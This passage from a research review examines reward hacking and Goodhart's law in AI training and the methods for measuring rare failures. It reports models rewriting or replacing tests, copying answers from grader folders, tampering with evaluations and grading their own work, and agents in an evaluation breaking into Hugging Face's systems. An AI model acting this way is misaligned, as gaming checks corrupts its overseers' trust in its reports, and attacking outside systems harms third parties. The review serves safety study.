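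This is fairly good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical concern for these two models. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and both models are small by current standards. Other scores might behave differently. Kwa and colleagues mention trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping a trading system's reward would remove the heavy tail, but the reward would no longer reflect the size of the largest gains and losses.

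*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, where further optimization becomes useless, from a *strong* one, where it becomes harmful. The paper uses the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the options with the highest proxy scores to tell them apart. When both the goal and the error are normally distributed, this correlation shrinks toward zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, with a heavy tail like 1/x³, the correlation becomes negative, and the average value of the goal rises and then falls back to where it started.

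For this last case, they suggest a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. With an overall correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, choosing from less than the top 14% could be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits apply only to that pair of distributions. In another example, where the goal also had a heavy tail but a thinner one than the error's, the harm began only when selection was stricter than about one option in 4 million.

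### When errors depend on quality

The theorems rely on independence between an answer's quality and the error in its score, but this is their least realistic assumption. An elaborate answer may be harder to score reliably than a simple one, and also more likely to be very good or very bad. Sometimes the dependence helps, as when a correct formal proof is easy to check.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails, which together with independence should mean that quality keeps rising. Yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and they think quality most likely fell because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They leave open the possibilities that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the public models too.

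The problem remains even if the score is right on average at every level of quality. In an example based on one from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact, except for outputs within 1 point of average quality, where it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores come from this noisy range, so no amount of selection can bring average quality above 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because outputs near the top of the noisy range need the least error to score highly.

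If the noisy range instead runs from 3 points below average to 1 point below, the same reasoning gives a limit of −1. Strong selection is then worse than no selection, even though the score has no bias at any level of quality and no heavy tail. As in Arbital's ten-action example, the search selects bad options because their scores are the least reliable.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more extreme version. They construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but worse options have heavier-tailed errors. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. This result is closer to the classic claim than any that assumes independence, but it shows only that such a case is possible.

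They also simulated a service that recommends content to users whose tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift, and its overall correlation with the goal was 0.8. Among 100,000 versions of the recommendation algorithm, the one with the highest proxy score achieved 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best available version. The two differed only in step size, 0.19 instead of 0.31. So selecting on a proxy can lose nearly all the achievable value even when the selected version doesn't look unusual.

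If the proxy's error is not independent of true quality, almost any outcome is possible in principle. To predict what strong selection will do, researchers then need to know which kinds of output have unreliable scores, as well as the shape of the error distribution.

### Selection and training reach different failures

Selection and training can have similar effects on outputs that the starting model produces reasonably often. *Best-of-Poisson*, a variant of best-of-n from Khalaf and colleagues, comes close to the distribution that ideal KL-penalized training would produce. In Wahi's five-output example, average quality peaks at 0.67 under ideal KL-penalized training, almost the same as under best-of-n.

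The methods differ much more on outputs that the starting model almost never produces. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, while the factor e^(A/w) has no upper limit. A failure with a base rate of one in 10^30 and an advantage of 1 point would reach 50% of outputs at 1/w = 69. Best-of-n would need about 7 × 10^29 draws to reach the same share. The starting model could technically produce such a failure too, but as Wahi points out, training can make it likely enough to occur in practice.

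Actual training, however, works from outputs that the model has sampled, so it needs a route to the failure and does not jump straight to the optimum. Suppose that a coding model can cheat by altering a test, which takes three steps, and that the starting model takes each step with probability one in 1,000 once it has taken the previous ones. The probability of the whole sequence is then one in a billion. If each step earns a little extra reward and each training round has 10,000 attempts, the first step would appear about ten times in the first round. Once training had made that step common, the second would start to appear, and then the third. The full sequence might appear after a few hundred thousand attempts instead of a billion.

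If the first two steps earn nothing, there is no such route, and 100,000 attempts have a 0.01% chance of including the complete sequence. Best-of-n tests with a practical n would probably miss the failure in both cases, so good results on them are weak evidence about what training against the same score would produce. The formula for the ideal optimum can also mislead, by predicting a failure that training never produces.

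Training can also spread a failure from one prompt to others. Best-of-n must find a high-scoring boast separately for each post, but training changes the model itself, so boasting learned on one post may also appear on posts where it used to be much rarer. Under selection, the failure might become the usual result at very different values of n for different prompts. Under training, it might become the usual result for all of them at about the same time, and average quality would then fall more abruptly than their separate base rates suggest.

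## What have studies that look at the kind of failure found?

Since 2022, several groups have described or counted the failures of AI systems that could exploit a flawed reward, rather than measuring only average quality. Their experiments test different premises of the classic argument, and only some follow a single model through training.

### The cars that stopped merging

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained *policies*, which are networks that choose actions, in four simulations. The policies controlled cars in traffic, set restrictions during an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks. Some gave a real goal the wrong weight, and others measured the wrong quantity or covered only part of the road network. For each proxy, the researchers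 trained policies of many sizes and compared the proxy reward with the true reward.

Under five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the policies got larger. Under four of those five, behavior also changed abruptly when true reward fell, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

In their main example, cars joined a highway from a ramp. Simulated human drivers controlled most of the cars, and the policy controlled the acceleration of those on the ramp. The real goal was a short average commute without hard acceleration, but the proxy replaced commute time with average speed. Under small policies, the cars on the ramp merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger policies kept those cars stopped on the ramp.

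A made-up example shows why this raised the proxy reward. Suppose 20 cars, one of them on the ramp, each have a kilometer to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 average 24 meters per second and take about 42 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 average 26 meters per second, which raises the average speed of all 20 to 24.7. Those 19 trips now take about 38 seconds each, but the car on the ramp never arrives. Even if its trip counted as only 300 seconds, the average commute would rise to about 52 seconds.

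This fits much of the classic argument. Stopping the car earned more proxy reward than merging smoothly, larger policies could find this solution, and it is a different kind of failure from merging badly. Pan and colleagues also say that phase transitions give little warning, so extrapolating from visible trends will miss some of them. They tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. In the merging task, two of their three detectors did little better than chance at ranking bad policies as more suspicious than acceptable ones.

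However, they plotted average rewards and described what small and large policies typically did, without tracking how often each policy failed. A medium-sized policy might already have blocked the ramp in one run out of a hundred, and a failure that steadily becomes more likely can still look abrupt on a plot of average rewards. They also trained a separate policy at each size, so most of the plots don't show how one policy changes as optimization pressure rises.

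The merging proxy was also unusually poor, because it correlated negatively with true reward. In most of the tests the correlation was strong and positive, yet true reward still fell in some of them. The merging example is therefore better evidence about choosing a bad measure than about optimizing a good one too hard.

Two of the other tasks show that average reward and kind of failure can be only loosely connected. In the insulin task, the true reward was the patient's expected cost, while the proxy was health risk. Larger policies gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but cost more than it saved in emergency visits. True reward fell without any abrupt change in behavior. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. True reward did not fall as the policies grew, so this proxy was not among the five. But some agents found a bug that held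 the plane still at the start of the level, where it survived without playing the game.

### How a cheat takes over a training run

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts failures during training with an arithmetic game, because researchers can check every answer exactly. The player combines several numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test that checks its answer in another, and it returns both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 if it doesn't. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle, and the researchers kept it out of training. They counted an answer as reward hacking if it passed the test without solving the puzzle.

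The goal of one puzzle was to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A model that couldn't find a solution calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. Another model rewrote the test to accept any answer.

The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then trained the models that had not cheated to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

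After this imitation stage, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with the same model, cheating stayed near zero.

This is good evidence that optimization can turn a rare failure into the usual result, and that whether this happens can depend on a small difference in the starting model. The researchers also varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. Three small models began cheating sooner with 10% or 20% than with 5%. This is consistent with the odds formula for KL-penalized training, if more cheating examples give the starting model a higher base rate of cheating.

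Cheating and answering correctly both score 1 here, but training can still favor cheating. A model that can solve 70% of the puzzles averages 0.7 by trying honestly and 1 by rewriting the test.

Khalifa and colleagues then compared how two models cheated when each always chose its most likely next token:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
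| Answers that cheat | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Cheats that rewrite the test | 100% | 0% |
| Cheats that change the target | 0% | 100% |

The two models had different dominant failures. The researchers conclude that the imitation stage taught a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. This is plausible, because o4-mini's cheats included rewriting the test. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training route from the effect of the model.

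Neither cheat is clearly new in the sense that the classic argument requires. The larger model's training data included rewriting the test. The smaller model was not trained on examples of cheating in this experiment, but it might have occasionally changed the target before any reinforcement learning.

Cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a judge model classed 3% of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests as cheating, compared with 38% after both stages of training. These solutions copied expected answers from the visible tests or returned a fixed value, neither of which the arithmetic game had rewarded. The judge checked only for these kinds of cheating, so there may have been others. The result supports the idea that training can spread a failure beyond the prompts where the model learned it.

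### A lull before the takeover

Cheating does not always grow steadily. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard problems from the coding practice site LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could rewrite the tests, though the prompt never suggested it.

With each of five random seeds, both models went through the same three phases:

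| Training steps | What the models did |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked the program, which failed them |
| About 10 to 25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success |
| After about 25 | Replaced the tests with a line that prints a message such as "All tests passed" |

After training, the two models cheated on 99.9% and 78.9% of the problems in a separate test set when they had access to the tests.

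Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest work earned so little reward. To test this, they first used easier problems. The 4-billion-parameter model then kept solving problems honestly, while the smaller model, which solved fewer of them, still returned to cheating. Next, they limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, which contained 256 attempts. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to cheating sooner. Because these tests directly changed how much reward came from honest work, they provide stronger evidence than a correlation would. The results also fit the arithmetic for the number puzzles, where cheating has a larger advantage if honest attempts usually fail.

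The evidence is mixed on whether there was warning that cheating would take over. The model often tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, and only its success was new, so anyone who counted attempts would have known about the danger. But someone who checked the model at step 20, shortly before cheating took over, would have seen cheating decline and honest effort increase. Failed cheats receive little reward, so training makes them less common, which can explain the lull even if the model isn't hiding its intentions.

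The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the honest phase made the models better at cheating by helping them learn what would pass. The models may instead have come across the print statement by chance, and training would then have reinforced it.

### Does the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate count new failures?

A high rate of failure after training might include failures that the starting model already had. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to separate the two. They trained models from the Qwen3-VL family, which accept images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward depended mostly on whether the model refused:

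| Type of question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 0.5 |

A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, classed answers as reward hacking if, for example, they refused without need, fell back on a stock phrase or ignored the picture. After the smallest model was trained on this reward, 42.6% of its answers to clearly risky or clearly harmless questions were classed as reward hacking.

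The *Newly Rewarded Failure Rate* looks only at questions where the trained model's answer has a higher proxy reward than the starting model's answer:

Newly Rewarded Failure Rate = share of trained-model answers that are hacks, among those whose proxy reward went up

In several settings, this rate was higher than the overall rate of reward hacking. Yao and colleagues take this to confirm that reinforcement learning creates new failures.

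That doesn't follow, because the rate takes no account of whether the starting model's answer was a hack too. The reward includes a penalty of 0.01 per word. If the starting model needlessly refuses a question in 30 words and the trained model refuses it in 20, the proxy reward rises by 0.1, but the failure is the same as before. An invented set of 100 questions shows how far this could go:

| | Questions | Questions where proxy reward went up |
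|---|---|---|
| Both models' answers are hacks | 40 | 30 |
| Neither model's answer is a hack | 60 | 20 |

The overall rate of hacking is 40%. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%, even though training has created no failures. A high value still means that gains in proxy reward went disproportionately to bad answers. To count new failures, one would measure how often the trained model hacks on questions that the starting model handled acceptably.

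Other results from the same experiments are better evidence that training did harm. The judge also scored both models' answers to each question from 0 to 10. Under the crude reward, 54.9% of the largest model's answers were worse than the starting model's, and the average score fell by 0.64. A better reward, which also compared each answer with a reference answer, raised the average by 0.22, but 26.4% of the answers still got worse. Some answers would have got worse by chance, since two answers from the same model can differ in quality.

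### Do larger models cheat more?

Pan and colleagues found that larger policies often exploited a flawed reward more. In the image experiments, the share of answers that were reward hacking fell as the models grew:

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answers | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

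The crude reward suggests a possible reason. If a model thinks a question is risky with probability p and otherwise harmless, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing is therefore better whenever p is above one third. A small model that often can't tell whether a picture is dangerous would do best to refuse many harmless questions, while a larger model that recognizes a harmless question earns more by answering it. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, greater ability reduced hacking by making the honest answer easier to find.

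In the merging task, greater ability instead helped the policies find the exploit. Greater size can help or hurt, so neither result supports a general rule, and the number puzzles don't either. After imitating o4-mini, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated far more than the models with 3 and 4 billion, but a Llama model with 8 billion hardly cheated.

The choice of training algorithm can also change how the hacking rate varies with model size. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points to one exact refusal phrase and much less to everything else. With DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model, while with RLOO it stayed at 67–68%.

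### What happens when someone closes a loophole?

Yudkowsky predicted that blocking one bad solution will often just lead to another, and one change to the reward in the image experiments may have had this effect. The reward with reference answers did not check whether an answer matched the picture, so the researchers added points for mentioning objects in the picture and a penalty for unsupported words. A model could get these points by naming objects without using them to answer the question. After the change, the rate of reward hacking rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at all four model sizes. With only 320 test questions, a difference that small could be chance at any one size, but a rise at all four is more convincing.

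An earlier change to the same reward worked much better. Adding the reference answers and no longer rewarding the model for refusing ambiguous questions lowered the rate of hacking at every size.

Khalifa and colleagues also used a penalty to reduce cheating to below 20% in their number puzzles, while honest performance recovered. But the penalty applied to any answer that passed the test without solving the puzzle, so it covered every cheat at once. They did not test whether a model penalized for only one cheat would switch to another.

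The broadest test of this kind, Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), gave tasks to 13 finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks included searching logs, reconstructing damaged records and speeding up programs, and the models could run commands and edit files. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, but it came across a folder meant for the grader and copied the answers from there. When Thaman removed access to the folder, o3 searched the log as asked.

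Across all models and tasks, a set of such protections cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. So when the models lost an exploit, they apparently did the work in most cases instead of finding another one. This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction at this level of optimization pressure, but the test was fairly gentle because nobody had trained these models against the protected tasks, and further training might have led them to other weaknesses. Thaman also used fixed rules to identify exploits, and those rules could miss an unfamiliar kind.

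### Comparing models and tasks

Thaman sorted the exploits into six categories. A model could read leaked answers, tamper with the code that measures the result, skip required steps and fake their output, take advantage of weak format checks, tailor its work to visible tests, or disrupt the grading. The models differed in how often they used exploits and in which categories were most common:

| Model | Exploit rate | Most common categories |
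|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | Leaked answers |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | Leaked answers, weak format checks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | Skipped steps, weak format checks |
| o1 | 6.8% | Skipped steps, tampering |
| o3 | 11.8% | Tampering, skipped steps |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | Skipped steps, tampering |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and their initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals for their exploit rates do not overlap (0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero), which is consistent with reinforcement learning making exploits more common. Reinforcement learning might also make models more likely to interfere with the evaluation rather than just use answers they happen to find.

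The evidence for a change in kind is much weaker than the evidence for a difference in rate. Each model had 275 results, one for each of the six steps in 40 tasks and one for each of 35 longer chains of tasks. DeepSeek-V3's 0.6% therefore represents only about two exploits, too few to show which kind it usually commits. The rates for individual groups of tasks are also hard to reconcile with these numbers. Thaman reports 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one group of tasks, but a single exploit among that group's roughly 70 results would be more than 1%.

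Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their later training, not just in the use of reinforcement learning. It also has only one data point per model, so it can't show how a failure grows with optimization pressure. No failure dominated in any of the 13 models, since even R1-Zero used an exploit of any kind in only 13.9% of cases.

Harder versions of the tasks offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to solve honestly, with successful honest solutions needing a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, for example from 13.9% to 22.3% in R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be convincing by itself, but the pattern across models fits the finding that cheating becomes more common when honest reward is scarce. Good behavior on easy tasks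 therefore doesn't reliably predict behavior on hard ones.

The kind of task can matter more than its difficulty. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 17 language models on 38 research tasks. Each model had one session per task, and nobody asked it to cheat. Every model reward hacked at least three times, for a total of 105 cases. The rate was 30.5% on open-ended tasks, where a model could make claims that left little trace in its code, and 2.9% on tasks that required a specific working program.

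In one task, the models had to certify the quality of a machine-learning model, and every model that ran the task built its own evaluation and graded itself. The study supports the premise that a failure can occur only if the task makes it possible, since the models cheated far more where the task left room for it. The study did not vary optimization pressure, so it does not test whether stronger optimization makes failures more common.

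Huang and colleagues also looked for the moment when cheating began in 57 of the sessions, and found it in 51. The median starting point was 71% of the way through the session. The models may have turned to cheating after honest attempts failed, or may have taken that long to notice an opportunity. In 27 sessions, cheating followed an observation such as finding the correct labels in a file.

More capable models did not clearly cheat more. The rank correlation between a model's tendency to cheat and its score on a general capability index was 0.11 across 16 models. With a programming benchmark in place of the index, the correlation was −0.41. With so few models, neither correlation is enough to establish a trend.

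### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the attack the following month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

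The incident shows that present-day agents can attack a real organization while pursuing a score, which is far more serious than rewriting a test in a number puzzle. But it can't show how the rate of such failures changes with optimization pressure, because there are no matching runs at lower and higher pressure.

The behavior in the incident could arise in several ways, not only through adversarial Goodhart. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on evaluation and safety, that a symptom alone does not identify which variant of Goodhart's law is at work. They also caution that an earlier set of cases reported by METR should not be used to estimate how common such behavior is.

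The same caution applies to the numbers in METR's report on the attack. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, but they were exchanging messages and files with one another, so their decisions were not independent. We therefore cannot infer from this proportion how often a single agent would have attacked by itself.

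## How can rare and unseen failures be measured?

By the end of training, cheating on the number puzzles was so common that a few hundred answers were enough to measure it. Forecasting that a failure will become this common requires measuring it much earlier, when it might appear in at most one output in 10,000. At that rate, a random sample contains few or no failures, and most of the outputs that a judge model flags may be false alarms.

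### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a tester checks N outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

95% upper limit on p = 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, 3,000 clean outputs rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000. The same calculation shows how many outputs the tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Measuring the rate takes many more. A count of k rare events has a standard error of about √k, so the tester needs about 100 failures to know the rate to within 10%.

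| True failure rate | Outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Outputs for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

A sample with no failures is even weaker evidence about what will happen under selection. After 30,000 outputs without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in 10,000. At that rate, best-of-n with n ≈ 7,000 would select a failure about half the time if no other output scores higher.

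Large developers can sample on a bigger scale. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. They point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

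Sampling one answer per prompt can also miss failures that occur only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five chat models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one that a judge model classed as harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

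### When most alarms are false

With 10,000 answers per request, a tiny error rate in the judge could produce results like these. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never gave a harmful one. The Olmo result suggests that this judge was more accurate. If it erred equally often on every request, then it wrongly flagged only about two answers in 100,000, even if every flag on Olmo's answers was false. The same error rate would produce false alarms on about 18% of Llama's requests, far fewer than 74%. So most of the Llama answers flagged as harmful probably were harmful, unless the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

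Many judges are much less accurate. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000, and a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. Out of a million outputs, it produces the following:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about one in 112. Someone who counted every flag as a failure would estimate the failure rate at about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

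If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a standard correction recovers the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected failure rate is (0.010089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or one in 10,000. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the judge flags 1.1% of good outputs but the tester believes it flags 1%, the estimate is 12 times too high. If the judge flags 0.9%, the estimate is negative. To measure a 1% false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about a million good outputs by hand, and with that much labeling they could count the failures directly.

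Two-stage labeling avoids most of this problem. The judge screens every output, and people then check the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. The estimate is

true rate = (share flagged × share of flags that are real) + (share not flagged × share of those that are failures)

In the example, people would check about 10,000 flagged outputs instead of a million and find 90 failures. They have to check carefully, because wrongly confirming even 1% of the false alarms would add about 100 failures that never happened.

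Failures among the outputs that the judge did not flag are still hard to measure. If people check 3,000 of these outputs and find no failures, up to one in 1,000 could still be failures, which is ten times the true overall rate. It can help to check more of the outputs that the judge came close to flagging, as long as the estimate gives each one less weight to make up for the extra sampling. Testers can also plant known failures to see how many the judge catches, but this only covers kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. If the judge misses every instance of a new kind of boast, no correction based on its flags will reveal them.

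Khalifa and colleagues avoided these problems in their number puzzles because a program could check the arithmetic exactly. Without such a check, even a successful forecast is hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues used a GPT-5 model to classify both the simulated replies and the real ones after release. Across 60 combinations of failure category and model release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is good evidence that the simulated conversations resembled real ones, but a grader with a constant false-alarm rate would inflate both rates and could make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

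The simulation also badly underestimated one kind of failure, in which GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The researchers had forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every failure would stay as common as it was in the previous model. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate had changed by at least half. Forecasts are most useful for those categories, because the previous model's rate is already a good estimate when little has changed.

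### Forecasting the worst query

A model's developers may test it on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict how the model will behave across those millions of queries, even if it behaves well on every test query.

Their method relies on a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one random answer to that query shows the behavior in question. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and one that does so once in a billion will both look safe in an ordinary test, but the first is much closer to causing trouble. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

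score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the tail of a distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume a form called the Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

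log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest-scoring queries in the test and extend the line. With 1,000 queries, those ten run from roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%. In this invented example, the first two rows come from the test and the other two are forecasts:

| Rank of query | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | −2.63 |
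| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which is the same as multiplying −log p by two thirds. None of the 1,000 test queries would be likely to produce a failure in a single try, but 100,000 queries should include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

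Many queries that are not especially dangerous individually can also add up to a large combined risk. If 100,000 users each send a query with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer is 63%. Researchers can use the same fitted line to forecast this combined risk.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous subjects in chemistry and biology. They measured how likely four Claude models were to reply to each query with one particular harmful sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so they could calculate this directly, without sampling answers or relying on a judge. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest value of this probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

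As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, which amounts to assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution. The results were:

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Typical error as a factor | 50 | 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The baseline probably does worse because typical queries largely determine its shape, while the forecast is about extreme ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is, and the straight line produced fewer than half as many as the baseline. Its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. The researchers report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so some of the others must have missed by far more. The fit depends on only ten queries,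 so one unusual query can shift the whole line. The average error fell by about a factor of five when the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000.

Testing for one fixed sentence also misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 answers per query, or 500 on subjects where failures were rare, and counted those containing a key term. They excluded subjects where any query in a set of 100 produced the key term at least half the time, because a developer would have little need for a forecast there. The average forecast error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but the test used a single model and 10,000 queries in total.

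The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test it on changes in what users ask, and they tested it over at most a thousandfold range in the number of queries. Extrapolating a straight line also can't predict a query that works in a completely different way, such as one containing a secret trigger phrase, if the test included nothing like it.

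The main limitation of the forecasts is that they extrapolate over the number of queries to a fixed model, not over optimization pressure. When more people use a summarizer, its probability of boasting about any given post stays the same, but more boasts are likely to appear in total. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning change the probability itself, so even a perfect forecast for the starting model could be useless for the trained one. Researchers would have to fit a new line at each level of optimization pressure and see how the lines moved.

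### Making failures common enough to count

Jones and colleagues used fixed sentences because they needed elicitation probabilities that take little compute to calculate. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer that a judge can recognize. They first make harmful answers common through *activation steering*, which adds a chosen set of numbers to the model's internal state as it writes. They then sample from the altered model and correct for the alteration, a method called *importance sampling*.

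The correction gives each answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of samples. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the altered model fails in 20% of its answers. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 answers will be harmful, with an average weight of one in 2,000. Their total weight is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need a million answers to find as many failures.

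This method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is convincing only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, because the researchers drew 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which would contain about one failure at that rate. For one request, they report a probability of five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling.

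The method can go wrong without any visible sign. If the altered model never fails in one of the ways the original model does, the estimate leaves out those failures. The judge's errors can also have a large effect. A harmless answer that both models are equally likely to give has a weight of 1, so if the judge wrongly flags one such answer among 500 samples, it would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, twenty times the true rate in the example.

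Angell and colleagues also had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most effective rewording. A measured base rate can therefore be far too low if the sample misses a single prompt. If 99 prompts have a failure rate of one in a million and one has a rate of 19%, the average is about 0.2%. A sample without that one prompt would give an estimate that is too low by a factor of nearly 2,000.

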